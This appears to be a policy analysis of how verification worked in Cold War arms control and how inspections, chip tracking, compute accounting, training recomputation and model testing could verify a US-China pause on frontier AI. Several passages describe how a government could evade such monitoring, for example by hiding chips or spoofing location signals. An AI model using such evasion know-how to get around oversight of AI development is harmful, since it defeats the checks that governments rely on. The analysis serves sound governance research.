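SIPRI points out that none of these treaties defined national technical means, although they defined much more trivial terms in great detail. The vagueness meant that neither government had to describe its intelligence systems. The United States did not publicly admit to having photographic satellites until 1978. The treaties did forbid each side to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately hide things from it.

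This kind of checking worked well against large violations. The ABM Treaty restricted where each side could build large early-warning radars, since these took the longest to build of any part of a national missile defense. In 1983, American satellites spotted one at a prohibited site near Krasnoyarsk, Siberia, years before it could operate. Moscow at first called it a station for tracking objects in space, but admitted in 1989 that it broke the treaty and later tore it down.

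### INF, START and timely detection

The Soviet Union finally accepted foreign inspectors under Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on the military and was loosening official secrecy at home. He would also have been worse off without a deal than his predecessors, because in 1983 the United States had begun putting missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes.

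The Soviet Union came to accept foreign monitoring on its soil in steps. In the summer of 1986, it allowed American scientists to set up seismographs near its main nuclear test site. That September, at a conference in Stockholm, it agreed to let foreign officers inspect its military exercises. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 went much further. It eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, a total of 2,692. Inspectors visited bases, watched crews destroy the missiles, and were stationed continuously outside one missile factory in each country.

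The basic deal in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty resembled one that Moscow had rejected in 1981, when President Reagan offered to cancel the planned American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks in 1983. Between 1981 and 1987, Moscow's reservation point changed more than the American offer did.

After Gorbachev accepted intrusive inspection, the United States found that it wanted limits on inspection too. Early in 1987, American negotiators proposed short-notice inspections of almost any suspicious site. When the Soviet Union seemed ready to agree, American intelligence agencies and defense companies considered the prospect of Soviet inspectors in their own buildings, and the United States scaled back the proposal. A government that expects a refusal can demand more inspection than it would itself accept, so its demands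 may not reveal its reservation point.

The two sides also made inspection easier by agreeing to ban their longer-range missiles completely. An earlier plan would have let each side keep 100 warheads on these missiles. Under the complete ban, finding a single missile proved a violation, and neither army had a reason to train with such missiles or keep spare parts.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 could not use this shortcut, since it left each side with up to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. It combined satellites with data exchanges and a dozen kinds of inspection. Nobody expected these measures to catch every violation, so American officials asked whether they could detect a militarily significant one in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, had described this standard to the Senate in 1988 during the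 debate on the INF Treaty. Secretary of State James Baker applied it to START in 1992 and added that inspections should also reveal patterns of small violations.

By this standard, verification is good enough if D + R is less than P, where D is the time it takes to detect a violation, R is the time it takes to respond, and P is the time until the violation gives the violator a lead. Verification guards against breakout, in which a party secretly or suddenly resumes a banned activity to gain a lead. The response window is the time the other party has to answer a breakout before it produces that lead, or P − D if the breakout starts in secret.

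Suppose a country needs 36 months to build enough hidden missiles to gain a significant advantage. If its rival discovers them after 12 months and needs another 18 to build more of its own, verification is adequate, with six months to spare. If the violation produced that advantage in six months, even immediate detection would come too late, because the rival's response would still take 18.

Large nuclear arsenals made the test easier to pass. Each side had thousands of warheads, many of them on submarines, so a few dozen hidden missiles would not have let either country destroy the other's ability to retaliate. P was therefore long, and inspectors did not need to catch small violations.

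### The Biological Weapons Convention

A ban on biological weapons was easier to agree on than limits on nuclear ones, because most governments thought they were giving up little. Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, after advisers concluded that they added little to a nuclear deterrent. Without a treaty, the United States would therefore have had no biological weapons while other countries remained free to build them. The Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical weapons at the same time but dropped this condition in 1971.

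The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, six weeks before the SALT agreements were signed, and had no verification system. The equipment and microbes used to make vaccines can also make weapons, so satellites could not identify a violation, and even an inspector might struggle to. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

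The Soviet Union ratified the convention and secretly expanded its program. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, an organization that hid weapons work behind civilian research. The whole program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the program's existence in 1992.

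Without inspection, signing was no harder for a government that planned to cheat than for one that planned to comply, so the Soviet signature was little evidence of Soviet intentions. American compliance did not earn much trust either. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind after visiting former American weapons sites in December 1991.

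The convention still helped to make biological weapons disreputable, and the United States and Britain did not restart their programs. A deal without verification can be worth having if a government would keep to the limit anyway, or could tolerate the other side's cheating. But such a deal is dangerous if a government disarms only because it believes the other side has done the same.

### What carries over to AI

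In the test ban and SALT talks, negotiators could not agree on inspections for the activity that worried them most, so they limited what they could already check. An AI deal would probably develop the same way. Large data centers are visible and hold chips that governments can try to count, so compute is a candidate for limits, as missile silos were in 1972.

Better data and algorithms could create the same kind of gap in an AI agreement as multiple warheads did in arms control. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a ceiling on the compute used to train a model would not stop progress, because developers would still improve their data and algorithms. Both governments might keep to the ceiling while their models became much more capable. Negotiators could lower the ceiling as methods improved, but they would then have to keep renegotiating the most contentious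 number in the deal.

AI resembles biology in that the same equipment can have both civilian and prohibited uses, whereas a missile silo has no civilian use. The same chips can serve customers and train a banned model on the same day, so counting them would not reveal how they were being used. Private companies own most of these chips and have trade secrets to protect, so inspectors might face objections like those American defense companies raised in 1987.

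The standard of timely detection also applies to AI, but it may be hard to meet. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, and a developer that already has the chips would not need to build one. The current American lead is only about three to nine months, so a secret training run could matter within about three months. P may therefore be very short, whereas for ships and missiles it was usually measured in years. A country that fell behind in AI might also have no equivalent of a submarine fleet to guarantee its safety while it responded.

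Better verification could still make agreement possible, as seismology began to do for the test ban. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a group of Chinese and Western experts, argues that verification could expand the scope for cooperation between the two countries. It describes methods of varying maturity, based on oversight, mathematical or technical proof, and the computing infrastructure itself. The American error about earthquakes suggests that the two governments should compare technical data early, because secret figures that turn out to be wrong can look like bad faith to the other side and delay a deal for years.

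The United States and Russia accepted and used detailed inspections under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, but agreeing on inspections was not enough to preserve the treaty. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023 over American support for Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that Trump rejected Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits, and that the Trump administration wants a new agreement that includes China. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported in August, citing an unnamed source, that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

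Xi, Putin and Trump discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi did not repeat China's usual position that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate. That morning, Trump told Fox News that the Chinese would stop their buildup if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing" to do.

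Such a cut would leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads in its military stockpile, still nearly three times as many as China had in 2025. In 2020, Beijing said it would join talks only if Washington first came down to China's level. Beijing has not confirmed Trump's account, but if it is accurate, China has considerably relaxed that condition.

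## What inspectors would need to see, and what that would expose

In the nuclear talks, Khrushchev and later American defense companies resisted inspection because they feared what it would expose. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that such fears are the main obstacle to arms control. These fears are likely to matter for AI too, because the data center where an inspector would check a company's compliance also holds the company's most valuable secrets.

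### The transparency–security trade-off

Fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why governments so rarely agree to limit their weapons. A government can show that it is complying by letting the other side look around, and both then save the cost of an arms race. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspectors learned nothing except whether the other side was complying, there would always be a deal that both preferred. This holds even if one side could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly, since perfect monitoring would leave the slower side no worse off than it was without a deal. (The model treats arming as a pure cost. Frontier AI also brings profits and scientific advances, so harmless inspections would not guarantee a deal on AI.)

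Inspectors learn more than whether a country is complying. A team that visits a military base to look for banned missiles may also find out how best to attack it. Inspections must therefore be thorough enough to deter cheating, but reveal so little that the inspecting side would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned. The first requirement sets a minimum level of inspection, and the second sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal that needs inspectors is possible.

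Suppose Washington needs at least a 60% chance of catching a secret Chinese training run before it finishes. Suppose also that any inspection with more than a 40% chance of catching one would reveal so much about Chinese AI that Washington could gain by quitting the deal and using the information. Beijing would refuse anything above 40%, so there would be no deal. An inspection method that revealed less might raise Beijing's limit to 70%, and then both sides could accept any chance of detection from 60% to 70%.

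One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never convinced the United States that the programs were over, and it invaded in 2003. Saddam also wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons, so fear of exposure was probably not his only motive. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that a general limit on arms would have required, because they might have revealed its military weaknesses. Large warships were easier to limit because spies could count them without inspections.

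The trade-off is worst when inspectors have to look closely and other secrets are nearby. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) assesses 24 military technologies on how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use each technology. Wide use gives inspectors more chances to see things unrelated to the deal.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
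|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognize** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspection |
| **Military use is hard to recognize** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone", and AI seems to belong there, since the same model can often both write advertisements and look for weaknesses in an enemy's software. But training a frontier model is narrower. It takes thousands of specialized chips, mostly in large data centers that a few companies run, so in this respect it is closer to enriching uranium. A limit on large training runs may therefore be possible even if a limit on military uses of AI is not.

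### What each side would expose

An inspector in a frontier data center might come across model weights, training methods, customers' data and military work. The weights are unlike most things an inspector could see at a missile base, because anyone who copies them has the model. Parrack's warning that China could close most of the American lead by stealing weights or algorithmic secrets applies to inspections as well as hacking.

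Beijing has less to fear for its model weights, since Chinese companies publish many of their best models, but more to fear from a count of its hardware. The count would show how short of computing power China is and which restricted Nvidia chips had reached the country, which would help Washington find the smugglers. A list of data centers would help anyone planning the sort of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be riskier for closed states in general, because the press in an open country has already reported much of what inspectors would find.

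Military sites would be the hardest to open to inspectors. According to an analysis from CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University, nuclear weapons and other key strategic capabilities are too sensitive for much mutual transparency in the near term. But if a deal exempted military data centers, each government would know where the other could cheat.

Some researchers have tried to design checks that reveal less. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides verification into two tasks, checking whether declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and detecting any undeclared uses. It proposes six largely independent layers: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, physical sensors, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. A full version of any one layer could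 verify compliance on its own, and a cheater would have to get past all of them.

Shih and colleagues treat their oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based methods as complementary, and begin by turning broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, "neither country will develop dangerous AI" is too broad to check, but someone could check whether any data center on a given list ran a training job above a certain size in March.

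### Finding the chips

The least intrusive useful check is whether a country has declared all its large stocks of AI chips and whether they are where it says they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on a search for secret data centers, because the supply chain is narrow, while covert data centers may be hard to detect and developers are learning to train one model across many sites.

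Inspectors would visit each declared site, count the chips, compare the total with factory and sales records, and install cameras to check that no chips are removed. This resembles what the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the agency's tools with possible AI equivalents one by one. These inspections need no new technology. Inspectors would learn the number, type and location of the chips at a site, but not what the chips are computing.

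The records would be better for Nvidia's chips than for Huawei's, because Taiwanese customs data cover most Nvidia chips but not the chips that Huawei makes and sells in China. Washington would therefore want to see the records of Chinese chip factories, and perhaps station inspectors at the factories. Beijing would have a reason to hide its smuggled chips unless Washington promised not to punish the companies that declared them.

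Chips could also report their own location. Servers at known places would send a chip a signal and time its answer. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometers away. A cheater can delay the answer, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. The method reveals only a chip's general location and requires no visit. But the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and if someone extracted the key, another device could answer from the wrong place. Scher and Thiergart think the method probably needs better chip security than exists today, and it would work only on new chips or on old ones with an extra processor added.

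Neither inspectors nor location signals would find chips that a country had never declared. A government would have to rely mainly on its own satellites, spies and intercepted communications to find them. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence as one of their six layers because a country can use it without the other's consent, but they say its effectiveness is unclear.

### Checking what the chips are doing

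Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to verify that nobody is using them for a banned training run. Companies could report how they use their chips, and by 2025 the European Union, the United States and China all had laws or initiatives that involved some self-reporting by AI developers. But the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

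Inspectors could check a company's reports through compute accounting, in which a data center's operator logs what its chips did and shows that the unaccounted-for hours are too few for a violation. Suppose a banned run would take 70 million chip-hours. A data center with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours a month, so if inspectors can confirm 97% of its log, the remaining 216,000 hours are far too few. But if the same 3% were unconfirmed across a country with three million chips, about 65 million hours a month would be unexplained, nearly enough for the run if developers could combine them. At that scale, either the accounts have to be very accurate or the rules have to stop distant chips from working together.

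Scher and Thiergart find the second option especially promising. Inspectors could let 128 chips exchange data freely with each other but give the group only a slow connection to the outside. This would hinder training but not ordinary use, as an invented example shows. A group that answers users' questions at 10,000 words a second sends out well under 100 kilobytes a second. To train a model with a trillion parameters, groups of chips normally have to exchange an update for every parameter, or about two terabytes, at each of many thousands of steps. Over a connection of one megabyte a second, a single exchange would take 23 days. Inspectors would need access to the building but would not have to see any code. The slow connection would become less effective if developers learned to train with much less communication.

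Inspectors can also use physical sensors. A power meter shows roughly how much computing a data center is doing, which inspectors can compare with the total in its log. The meter reveals little about the model, but it is weak evidence on its own. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use can reliably distinguish training from other work when a government is trying to disguise the training.

### Checking training records

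A more demanding claim is that a company trained a particular model with the code, data and compute it declared. The company would save a copy of the model at regular intervals and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the copy. Inspectors would later choose some intervals at random, and a trusted computer would repeat the training for each, starting from the copy saved at the beginning of the interval. The result should match the copy saved at the end, apart from small rounding differences.

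Inspectors could repeat a random sample of intervals from the run instead of the whole run. If 1% of the intervals were false, a check of 200 would have an 87% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% were false, the chance would be 18%. Sampling is therefore good for checking whether the record as a whole is accurate but poor for finding a brief falsification. Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, would help inspectors look for work that the company had left out of the record.

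The trusted computer would need the weights, the code and the training data, so the security risk is much higher than with a chip count. Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order" to build a data center that both governments trust with such material. Cankaya (2026) tries to avoid this problem in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Each side would bring computers it trusts, both sets would repeat the work, and the system would compare the results and strictly control what information came out. The two governments would have to trust those controls, but not each other's chips.

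Cryptography might further limit what inspections expose. An article in Lawfare explains that one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is correct, while revealing only the result. The idea also has support in China. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua's security research center, proposes tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. An outside party could check them without learning anything about the weights or data. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, such methods would raise the maximum level of inspection that the two countries could tolerate. Their main practical problem is that proving a computation usually takes far more computing than doing it, which is a serious obstacle to verifying the training of a frontier model.

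Security features built into the chips could record their work more cheaply and, according to Baker and colleagues, might eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But each government would have to trust chips from the other's suppliers. Beijing reportedly has cybersecurity concerns about Nvidia's H200, and Washington would hardly trust a Huawei chip's log of its own work. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors compare scans of finished chips with the published design, though they list this as an unsolved research problem. They expect that cheaters could get around methods based on chips, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress on such problems.

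### Testing the models

Inspectors could also test a finished model to check, for example, that it cannot help a beginner make a biological weapon, or that the version a company uses every day is the one that passed the tests. Many Chinese models can be tested without an inspection, because American officials can download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and test it as thoroughly as they like. Chinese officials cannot download the leading American models. Neither side can download models that the other's companies have built but not released, and those may be the most dangerous.

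A test of a private model puts both sides' secrets at risk. The company wants to protect its weights, and the testers may want to protect their questions, since a good test of whether a model can plan a cyberattack shows what the testers know about cyberattacks. Nvidia sells chips with a feature called Confidential Computing. Both sides can approve a program, which then runs in a sealed environment where neither can read the other's material. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of such tests to be available soon, but warned that current chips may not withstand attacks by a well-funded state. They also pointed out that the science of testing AI is young. Even a secure test of the right model may therefore miss what it can do.

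American laboratories are starting to give domestic testers more access. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier AI companies committed in September to giving outside evaluators about as much access to training, testing and deployment as their own employees have. Apollo, which does such evaluations, warns that they may achieve little if the evaluators lack resources or companies ignore their findings. The US government is very unlikely to let Chinese evaluators have the same access. The two governments could instead exchange reports from their own evaluators, which would expose much less but would require each government to trust evaluators the other had chosen.

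### Interviewing the staff

Inspectors who interview staff can ask about almost anything, including whether a company has a secret project. Their evidence is what staff say and whether the accounts agree. Interviews and whistleblower programs need little new technology and have long been used in other fields.

Staff interviews are also the most intrusive option, because engineers know the laboratory's best ideas. An inspector who asks why a training run took half as long as expected may get an answer worth billions of dollars. Coe and Vaynman note that inspection teams can include spies looking for people to recruit, and private conversations with staff would give them an ideal opportunity. Rules could limit the questions to particular claims and require reports to stay confidential, but inspectors would still remember what engineers told them.

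Researchers disagree about how well interviews and whistleblower programs would work. Scher and Thiergart call them "likely to be effective", while Baker and colleagues say their effectiveness is unclear and depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If each person in a secret project had a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report that year would be 92% with 500 people and 22% with 50.

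In a closed state even 0.5% may be too high. The Soviet biological weapons program employed tens of thousands of people, yet its scale stayed hidden from the West until a defection in 1989. Whistleblowing may therefore expose American violations more often than Chinese ones, and Washington could see that as a reason to demand more inspection of other kinds. If AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project will also need fewer people, so fewer could report it.

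### Pilots and readiness

Engineers have begun to build some of this equipment. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering company Amodo, describes two pilots under way in 2026. Amodo is combining network taps with recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures.

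Amodo's account does not include how often either system catches a false claim or how much information it leaks, the two numbers that would show whether a system could satisfy both governments. The pilots are also small. A rack usually holds a few dozen chips, whereas the methods Baker and colleagues describe are for thousands of chips running for months. The field is growing. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them.

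Forecasts for larger systems depend on how much governments spend. In 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concluded that, with a serious effort, inspectors could verify rules for AI work in data centers within a few years. It also found that existing hardware is enough for some agreements. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. Two years later, Amodo's and Lucid's pilots are still the size of server racks.

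Governments do not have to wait for this equipment if they are willing to give inspectors more access. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical inspections can often replace missing technology. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras, disconnect cables and interview staff today. But with less advanced equipment, inspectors have to see more for themselves, so each side exposes more.

Another possibility is to switch the chips off. David (in Somerville) (2026), who is not an expert in the field, argues in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centers turn back on. An idle data center uses little electricity, and inspectors can confirm that it is idle without learning anything about its models.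 This almost eliminates the trade-off between transparency and security, but companies and the public lose the services those chips provide. On this view, better verification technology would matter mainly because it would allow ordinary uses of AI to continue while inspectors check for banned ones.

The two countries could develop the equipment together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers verification research a suitable subject for cooperation between rivals. Shih and colleagues discuss how both sides could trust such work. Their paper came out five days after the Shenzhen summit and has Chinese and Western authors, so it is good evidence that some Chinese experts accept verification as a subject for joint work, but it does not show that Beijing would let inspectors in. Shih and colleagues say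 that finding mutually acceptable arrangements will take more research and testing, and discussions with the authorities and companies concerned.

### What inspectors could still miss

Even a complete set of working methods would leave gaps, because a country might keep some chips in small facilities it had never declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that earlier proposals do not specify how small a violation's compute needs can get before verification becomes infeasible. Sales records would reveal thousands of missing chips, but they might not reveal a few hundred.

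Progress in algorithms widens this gap every year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 30,000 chips to train today, and better methods cut the requirement by two-thirds each year. After three years it would take about 1,100, close to the bottom of the range that Baker and colleagues' methods cover. Inspectors who watched only large data centers would gradually miss more of the activity they were meant to find. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds that if a country's stock of compute grows during a pause, a secret project can reach the frontier sooner.

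Much AI development also happens outside large training runs. Developers can improve a model after its main training, or give it more computing time to work on each problem. Scher and Thiergart focus on the main training run but expect that governments may eventually need to limit these other activities too. If a deal restricts more kinds of work, inspectors have to examine more of a data center's ordinary business.

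Governments could try to slow algorithmic progress by restricting the research that produces it, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how they might check compliance. It warns that governments could misuse these verification methods, and that publishing them could help people evade the rules. Research restrictions also face a severe form of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. To tell permitted from banned research, inspectors would have to understand what a laboratory's scientists were working on, which is what laboratories most want to hide from rivals.

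## How long a pause can hold

Inspectors can show a government that its rival is complying today, but not that the rival will still want to comply next year. Because of this commitment problem, a deal that both governments want now can fail if either expects that breaking it will be advantageous later. This problem limits how long a pause on frontier AI could last, even with good inspections.

### Promises between rivals whose power is changing

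In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) goes further than Fearon and argues that states have a settlement they both prefer to war even when they want something they cannot divide. They could draw lots for it, with odds that match each side's chance of winning a war, and avoid the fighting. But the loser of the draw would have little reason to accept the result. Two governments that both want to build superintelligence first could likewise agree on who goes first, but nobody could force the other to wait.

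Promises are hardest to keep when power shifts a lot in a short time. Suppose one state is weak now but will soon be strong. To avoid a war today, it has to promise its rival a good share of future benefits, but the rival knows it will want that share back once it is strong. In Powell's model, a patient state attacks early if the expected shift in power outweighs what fighting would destroy. If a war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, the state attacks when it expects its rival's chance of winning to rise by more than 25 percentage points.

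With AI, racing while ahead is the equivalent of attacking early. Washington might refuse a five-year pause if it expected Huawei to close much of the gap in chips in that time, since Beijing could not credibly promise to leave those chips unused.

In *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Kocher summarizes a more hopeful argument by Alex Debs and Nuno Monteiro. They observe that dangerous shifts in power usually come from a decision to arm, and that new weapons take years to yield an advantage. If a stronger rival would see any buildup from the start, it can threaten to act before the weapons are ready, so the buildup never begins. On this view, the commitment problem leads to war only when a state can arm in secret or others are unsure whether it is arming.

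Monitoring might solve much of the commitment problem in an AI pause, if it exposed a breakout early enough for the other side to respond. But both countries would probably keep adding chips during the pause, legally and openly. The more chips a country has, the faster a secret project could move and the less time its rival would have to respond.

### The price of deterring a breakout

Gan built a model of this problem to test proposals such as Plan A, which includes a five-year pause by the United States and China. In the main example, a leader and a follower agree to stop making their AI more capable for 36 months while continuing safety research. Either can secretly break the deal.

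Gan values survival at 1 and sole control of the most advanced AI at another 4, which the countries split evenly unless only one of them advances. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Each country then faces four possible outcomes:

| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
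| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race and each gets a payoff of 1.0. Monitoring can make the pause hold if it deters a breakout and its burden is small enough that both countries still prefer the deal.

A country that breaks out of the pause and succeeds gets 3.2 instead of 2.5, a gain of 0.7. If the other side finds out in time and restarts its own program, the country that broke out gets 1.0, a loss of 1.5. The possible loss is about twice the possible gain, so a risk of discovery above about 32% (0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 1.5)) is enough to deter a breakout. The threat to restart is believable because a country that discovers a breakout gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by waiting.

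The monitoring needed for a 32% chance of detecting a breakout in time depends on the length of the response window. In Gan's model, proof of a breakout arrives at random, at an average rate of m findings a month, so the chance of at least one finding within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). At the start of the pause the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, so w is 12. The chance reaches 32% when 12m is 0.383, which makes m about 0.0319. At that rate the average wait for a finding is 31 months, much longer than the window, but a finding within the window is still likely enough to deter cheating.

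Before monitoring, each country gets 2.5 from a pause, compared with 1.0 from a race, so it will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by up to 1.5. Monitoring at a rate of m findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27m, so the highest rate either will accept is 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.0556 findings a month. A pause is possible at the start because it requires only 0.0319 findings a month. At that rate, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by about 0.86, to 1.64, which is still better than a race.

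A deterred government does not cheat, but if it did, it would succeed 68% of the time. That rate may be too high for a government that worries its rival will miscalculate and cheat. By Gan's formula, cutting the success rate to 10% would take about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for.

### Why the window shrinks

Gan assumes that the follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower learns from the leader's work and has less left to learn as the gap closes. In the model, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from such learning.

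During the pause, each country's compute doubles every six months. Research does not speed up in proportion, so research capacity doubles only once a year. The follower's AI stays as far behind as before, but a secret project that starts later has more chips and catches up sooner. Deterring it then takes more monitoring:

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings needed per month | Value of the deal after monitoring costs |
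|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The deal stops being worthwhile when its value falls below 1.0, the value of racing. This happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months. Monitoring could still deter a breakout after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

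A fixed standard for timely detection, like the one American officials applied to START, would also become outdated. Inspectors who could find a secret project within ten months would be fast enough at the start of the pause, but a year later the follower would overtake the leader before inspectors found the project.

Several changes could make the pause last longer or end sooner:

- If monitoring cost half as much, the deal would hold until month 31.8. After that, the remaining pause would be too short for the follower to catch up, so Gan's game no longer applies. If monitoring cost twice as much, there would be no deal even at the start.
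- If the follower also had to match the leader's safety research, the deal would hold until month 25.5. Gan illustrates the effect by lowering the assumed risk of catastrophe during cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which makes the deal more valuable and cheating less tempting.
- If the country that discovered a breakout needed a month to restart its own program, the deal would hold only until month 14.8. With a two-month delay it would end at month 10.9.
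- If compute doubled every three months, the deal would also end at month 10.9.

In this model, a pause has a time limit only because compute grows. Freezing both countries' chips would remove that limit, though Beijing would have good reason to refuse a freeze.

### How far to trust the 18.9 months

The date depends on invented values. Gan says that the numbers for survival and control are not based on evidence, and calls the other national values illustrative too. The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable than the date, because it depends only on compute growing and a secret project being able to use it.

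The main example also keeps the leader's window fixed at 12 months, although the leader's compute grows too. If 12 months of progress at full speed would give the leader a decisive advantage, its window shrinks faster than the follower's, and the deal ends at month 12.4. If the leader would need 18 months, the deal still ends at month 18.9.

China may also be better at independent research than Gan's follower, whose own research is only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. China has roughly an eighth of American compute. If it put the same share of its compute into research as the United States does and used it equally well, Gan's assumptions imply that it would do its own research at about 35% of the American pace. For followers close to that pace, Gan finds that the deal ends between month 2.5 and month 8. A six-month lag therefore gives Washington much less time if China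 does not depend on copying. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no pause would be possible at the baseline cost of monitoring.

The example may also exaggerate what a breakout achieves, because it counts passing the paused leader as success. In Gan's simulation, a leader that restarted on schedule after 36 months would still be first to build AI that outperforms human experts in every field. The follower therefore has little reason to cheat unless a brief lead is useful in itself, perhaps for a cyberattack or for sabotaging the other project.

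The monitoring cost covers money and effort but not the secrets that inspectors might expose. Including those secrets would be much like raising the monitoring cost, and the deal disappears if that cost rises by about three-quarters. Gan also assumes that every finding is true. Real inspectors could raise false alarms, as the US Air Force did when it misjudged the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and a false alarm could end a pause that both sides were keeping.

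Even when both tests are met, racing remains an equilibrium, because a government that expects the other to cheat does better by cheating too, despite the monitoring. The model shows when a pause could hold, but it doesn't show that the two governments would trust each other enough to keep one.

A more dangerous race does not always make the deal last longer. Gan replaced the game's 40% risk of catastrophe with the 80% risk from the paper's simulation of an all-out race. At first the leader would rather let the follower break out than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart is not believable and monitoring cannot deter anyone. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, so the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, and the deal then holds until month 10.4. When a race carries only a 28% risk, cooperation adds so little value that the deal ends almost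 immediately.

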